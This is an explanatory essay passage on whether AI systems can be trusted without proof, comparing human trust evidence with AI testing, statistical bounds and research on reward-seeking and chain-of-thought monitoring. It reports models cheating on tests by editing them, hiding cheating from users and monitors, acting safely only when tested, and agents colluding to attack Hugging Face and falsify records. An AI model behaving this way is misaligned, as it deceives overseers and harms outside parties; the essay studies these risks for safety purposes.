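Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help write a specification by proposing candidates, criticising them, and looking for cases in which two candidates give different answers. People could then judge those cases one at a time, which is easier than writing a complete definition.

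A proof checker can't verify that a specification means what people intended. Suppose a hospital asks an AI to formalise "no patient gets worse because of our treatment", and it writes "no patient's recorded condition gets worse after treatment". The hospital could meet this requirement by keeping no records. A careful reader would notice the mistake in a single line but might miss it among 10,000. Mechanical checking lets people safely use a proof from an AI they distrust, but it doesn't protect them when the AI writes the specification.

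World models also need facts that reasoning alone cannot supply. An AI can prove that the cart stops in time if people move at no more than 2 metres per second, but somebody has to find out how fast people in the warehouse move. AI may speed up this research too, but its record of proving theorems is weak evidence that it will make a world model accurate enough.

The British agency ARIA is still funding work on these problems. ARIA says the research area that Dalrymple described kept its full remit after the move of August 2026, and that the move affected no active funding. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Safeguarded AI as a programme within the new area, Trust Everything, Everywhere. It lists funding as open and describes teams working on formal verification, the mathematics behind it and how such AI would fit into society.

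## What good conduct shows when there is no proof

Some of the people most worried about advanced AI do not ask for proof that it is friendly. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that AI alignment was lethally difficult even without requiring "provable" alignment, a perfect match with human values, or certainty that the AI would not kill everyone. He would accept an AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, provided it could carry out some huge task that stopped others from building a deadlier one. He would count any outcome with survivors as a success, but he thought researchers were not on course to provide even good reason to expect one.

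He still believed people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he thought they would have to get it right with the first AI capable of killing everyone, using methods they had tested only on weaker ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares take the same position in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer "No." They think a proof of safety is probably impossible even in principle, because its assumptions about the real world might be wrong, and probably not worth what it would take even if it were possible. They approve of taking justified risks. They compare AI to a car and say they object because it is heading for a cliff, not because its seatbelts are faulty.

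Asking for good reasons to trust an AI is a much weaker demand than asking for proof, which MIRI had once considered necessary. Littman's remark that humans aren't provably friendly is no objection to this weaker demand. Nobody can prove that a surgeon will not murder her next patient, but the patient has good reason to believe she won't. People still dispute whether anyone can have equally good reasons to trust an AI.

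### How people trust without proof

Suppose Priya is thinking of hiring Joan to look after her small son. She first checks Joan's track record by ringing three families who have employed her. An AI can build up a much longer record than any childminder. Identical copies also share a record, so a copy that starts work today can be judged by how the others have behaved. But that record applies to only one version, because retraining can change a system's behaviour while its name stays the same.

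Priya also relies on what she and Joan have in common. She has been tired and cross with a screaming child, and she has a fair idea of what she would never do. By assuming that Joan is much the same, she can guess how Joan would behave in a crisis that none of the three families ever saw. This reasoning works less well for AI. A language model learns from human writing and may pick up some human decency, as Byrnes believes, but a system that works quite differently from a person inside could produce equally kind words.

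Joan has incentives to behave well, too. She wants her wages and a good reference, and she could go to prison if she hurt the boy. An AI earns no wages and cannot go to prison. Its training rewards good answers only if they score well. The company that sells the AI can lose customers or lawsuits, so it has a reason to prevent harm that people would notice and trace to the company.

If Joan behaves badly, Priya can dismiss her and call the police. The developers of today's AI can go further and withdraw every copy of a model at once. But this works only if someone notices the problem in time and the AI cannot prevent the withdrawal, so it depends on limits to the AI's power.

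Most of Priya's reasons for trusting Joan therefore have some counterpart for AI. The counterpart is weakest for shared human nature, which is the reason that matters most when Priya is out of the house and Joan faces something new.

### What people do when nobody checks

Several experiments have measured how far people deserve this kind of trust. For *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant walked up to the counter of a bank, theatre, post office, hotel or public office, said the wallet had been lying in the street, and hurried away. Each wallet was a transparent card case, so the employee could see a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also contained the local equivalent of $13.45. Cohn and colleagues then waited 100 days to see whether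 anyone would write to the owner.

Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the team also tried wallets containing $94.15. Employees there reported 46% of the wallets without money, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with $94.15.

Fear of punishment does not seem to explain this, because security cameras, onlookers and differences in American lost-property laws had little effect on the pattern. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it held a key, which was useful only to the owner, so some employees apparently cared about the owner. In surveys, people also said that keeping a wallet with more money in it would feel more like stealing.

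The results are good evidence against the idea that people behave well only when they have to. But employees failed to report 28% of the wallets with $94 in them, and average reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% across countries. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a large review that found cheating rates of about 50% in standard laboratory tests, such as reporting a private die roll for money. But it also cites two studies in which only 2.5% and 3.5% of participants told the biggest lie available.

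Obedience experiments are less encouraging. At Yale in the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a man a stronger electric shock each time he answered a question wrongly. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the first version that Milgram published, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts. In another version, two actors posing as volunteers refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 real volunteers continued to 450 volts.

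The psychologist Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's experiment in 2009. For ethical reasons he stopped everyone at 150 volts, when the actor first demands to be let out. By then 28 of 40 volunteers (70%) were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. A Polish team reported in 2017 that 72 of 80 people pressed all ten buttons in a similarly shortened version. Some of Milgram's volunteers later said they had doubted that the shocks were real, so the figures may exaggerate how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. Still, most of these volunteers had presumably never hurt anyone so badly, and good references would not have identified the ones who would obey.

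People also predicted both kinds of behaviour badly. Psychiatrists whom Milgram consulted expected about one person in a thousand to give the strongest shock. Cohn and colleagues asked 299 people to guess the American results of the wallet experiment, and the average guess was that employees would report 73% of the wallets without money but only 55% of those with $94. A group of 279 economists also expected slightly less honesty when the wallet held the largest sum. People therefore overestimated strangers' willingness to refuse in one experiment and underestimated their honesty when more money was involved in the other. They were predicting other humans in both cases, and they have even less to go on when predicting an AI.

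### People and AI on the same task

Few studies directly compare people and AI systems on tests of honesty. The best of them, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), examined what happens when people delegate their cheating. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, participants wrote instructions for a language model or a human agent, who would then report a die roll or declare income for tax on their behalf. Either kind of agent could earn the participant more by lying. One participant, quoted in Scientific American, asked for the right thing but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

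When instructions called for outright dishonesty, the language models were far more likely to comply than the human agents were. Explicit rules against cheating in the particular task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

The result concerns obedience to a dishonest boss, so it doesn't show that the models would cheat more on their own. It still matters for safety, because an accountant who refuses to falsify a tax return stops some fraud, and a company that replaces the accountant with a more compliant AI loses that protection.

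Results from repeating famous experiments with AI are harder to interpret. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2023 rerun of Milgram's experiment in which GPT-3 and GPT-4, playing the volunteers, gave a stranger increasing shocks on orders from an authority. But language models have very likely been trained on accounts of Milgram's experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) discusses the same problem with Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which actors all give the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant answers. A model that agrees with the actors may be yielding to social pressure, or it may have recognised the experiment and be reproducing the famous result. An effect that appears only when the prompt names the experiment would suggest recognition, although the name might also act as an instruction.

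Asking a model what it would do may not help much in predicting what it does. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) first measured how willing five models said they were to take shortcuts, using 200 dilemmas for each. It then gave them coding tasks that a faulty test made impossible to complete honestly. They could cheat by editing the test, or by rewriting their program just to pass it. Across 15 combinations of model and pressure, the correlation between stated willingness and actual cheating was 0.30, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. With so few combinations, a correlation this weak could easily arise by chance.

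Pressure raised the odds of cheating by 76%, which would take a model that otherwise cheats half the time to about 64%. In three of the models studied, only 72 of 264 cheating attempts came with a clear explanation of the problem to the user. What models said they would do and what they actually did were measured on different tasks, so this is weak evidence about how well models can predict their own behaviour. It is better evidence that users shouldn't expect a model to admit to cheating.

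### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an AI completes n separate test tasks without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often use a 95% upper bound, which is the highest failure rate that would still give this run at least a 5% chance. When n is large, the bound is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)^n is close to e^(−3), or about 5%.

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. For one person doing one job at a time, that could be good enough. But if people use the AI 100 million times, that rate would mean 100,000 failures. To lower the bound to one failure in 100 million uses, testers would need 300 million clean trials. The true rate might be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but 3,000 trials alone cannot establish that.

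Priya could manage with three references for Joan, rather than 3,000 trials, because she already believed that very few adults would deliberately hurt a child. If only one childminder in 10,000 is dangerous, the risk is small even before she rings anyone. Statisticians call such a starting estimate a prior. People have a lot of evidence for their priors about other people, but nobody has a comparable record of powerful AI systems, most of which are new.

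The calculation also requires the trials to be independent. If testers ran 30 tasks 100 times each, the 3,000 trials may reveal little about how the AI would handle a thirty-first task. With only 30 independent trials, the bound is about 10%. The failures may not be independent in use either. Copies of an AI share their faults, so an unusual event that affects all the copies at once could cause most of the 100,000 failures in a single afternoon.

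The bound also doesn't measure how bad a failure would be, since a rude email and a deadly virus each count as one failure. Nobody can safely collect evidence about the worst failures, because the only fully realistic test of what an AI does when it could take over the world is to give it the chance. No such trial has been run, so we have no bound on how often an AI would fail one.

### When tests differ from real use

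The 3/n rule also fails if an AI behaves differently in tests. Suppose it recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those, but treats the other 1% like ordinary use. Then only about 30 of the 3,000 trials are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and the bound on the real failure rate rises to about 10%, or 10 million failures in 100 million uses. If the AI recognises every test, even 3 million clean trials would be no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

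An AI can learn to act safely only when tested, without anyone intending it. *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, from IBM Research, describes an experiment in which models trained on prompts in different styles learned to act safely in test situations and unsafely in real-world ones.

Training by reward creates another version of the problem. An automated grader scores a model's answers, and the model may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. Such a "reward-seeker" behaves exactly like a model that shares the developers' aims, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell the two kinds of model apart.

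Researchers took an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. The figures show how often the copies broke that promise.

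| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded completion | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

When both versions believed that honesty would be rewarded, the later one broke its promise 9% of the time and the earlier one 24%. But when the grader seemed to want the task finished, the later version broke its promise more than twice as often as the earlier one. A tester who tried only the first condition would have judged the later version more honest.

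The experiment does not show how often released models act this way, because the versions tested had no safety training and the effect varied between tasks. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that ordinary safety training would reliably remove the behaviour. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets the same high scores as an honest model, so training would not correct it.

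People can also behave well for the wrong reasons. Joan may be kind only because she wants a good reference, but nobody can test this by making two copies of her and giving them opposite beliefs about what her employer wants.

### Reading what an AI writes to itself

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a kind of evidence they never have about one another. In its *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, says that simple ways of monitoring this reasoning helped it catch models cheating in its tests. The models knew the cheating went against their users' intentions.

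The evidence is less useful if training changes what models write. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any released model. During it, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheating cases in which the model did not mention the cheating rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

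Someone who relied on the written reasoning would therefore have missed about 11 of every 100 cases at first and about 36 later, while seeing less and less talk of cheating. Such talk stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the pressure on written reasoning, so the pressure is a likely cause of the decline.

Developers can accidentally base rewards on a model's written reasoning even when they try not to. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes such accidents at Anthropic (CoT, or "chain of thought", means the written reasoning). It warns that people may then miss bad behaviour, or see it and wrongly conclude that the model did not intend it. So while reasoning that openly describes a plan to cheat is strong evidence of a problem, innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence of safety, especially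 when developers cannot rule out that rewards depended on the reasoning.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 gave investigators a rare look at how AI behaves when a test goes wrong. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible and had begun to look for ways to cheat.

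METR found that the agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the group trick the program that scored the test, and because they were inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. Agents had also successfully falsified entries in about 7% of the records METR examined.

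Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a forum version of the report, also mentions an agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

These figures are not a failure rate for AI products. The 90% comes from agents that were already using a board devoted largely to cheating, and most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype the company did not intend to release. METR had only six days at OpenAI, looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI tools that it described as often unreliable.

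But the incident does fit Großmann's warning that good behaviour by single agents may not carry over to a group. Milgram's volunteers were much less obedient when two others refused. These agents had hundreds of peers who were already cheating, and few seem to have resisted. METR had also documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to keep a systematic record of them and investigate the motives behind the worst ones.

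### Is an AI easier to assess than a person?

An AI is much easier to study than a person. Testers can rerun fresh copies of a model, and they can also retrain it to find out where its habits came from. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports a retraining experiment in which most of Gemini's safety-related traits seemed to come from its initial training on a large body of data and its later training on example answers, rather than from training by reward. The team warned that this might not hold for other models or later versions of Gemini.

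Investigators can also examine an AI's actions in much more detail than a person's. METR received about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote in their reasoning. Police investigating 700 human burglars would have to rely mostly on interviews and physical evidence. An AI can remove part of this advantage by falsifying its records, although METR could still detect many of the falsified entries.

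But an AI is harder to trust on the same amount of evidence. Three good references for Joan mean more than three for a new kind of mind, because Priya already knows so much about people. Joan is also unlikely to mistake an ordinary afternoon for a test. And she cannot look after a million children at once, so if she does something terrible, the harm is limited to the people she can reach.

These disadvantages matter more in some jobs than in others. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to draft letters to patients, and a doctor reads each one before it goes out. After 3,000 drafts without a serious mistake, the hospital has good reason to continue, because the doctor will probably catch many of the mistakes that remain. If the hospital then lets the AI change patients' medication without asking anyone, those 3,000 drafts are poor evidence that it will do this safely, because the AI was doing a different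 task and a doctor was checking its work.

The same problem is far worse with an AI that nobody could stop. Developers can test weaker versions, or simulate situations in which the AI seems to have great power. If these tests revealed dangerous behaviour, that would be a strong reason to stop development. Good behaviour would be reassuring only if the developers had reason to think the AI believed the situation was real and would act the same way once it could no longer be corrected.
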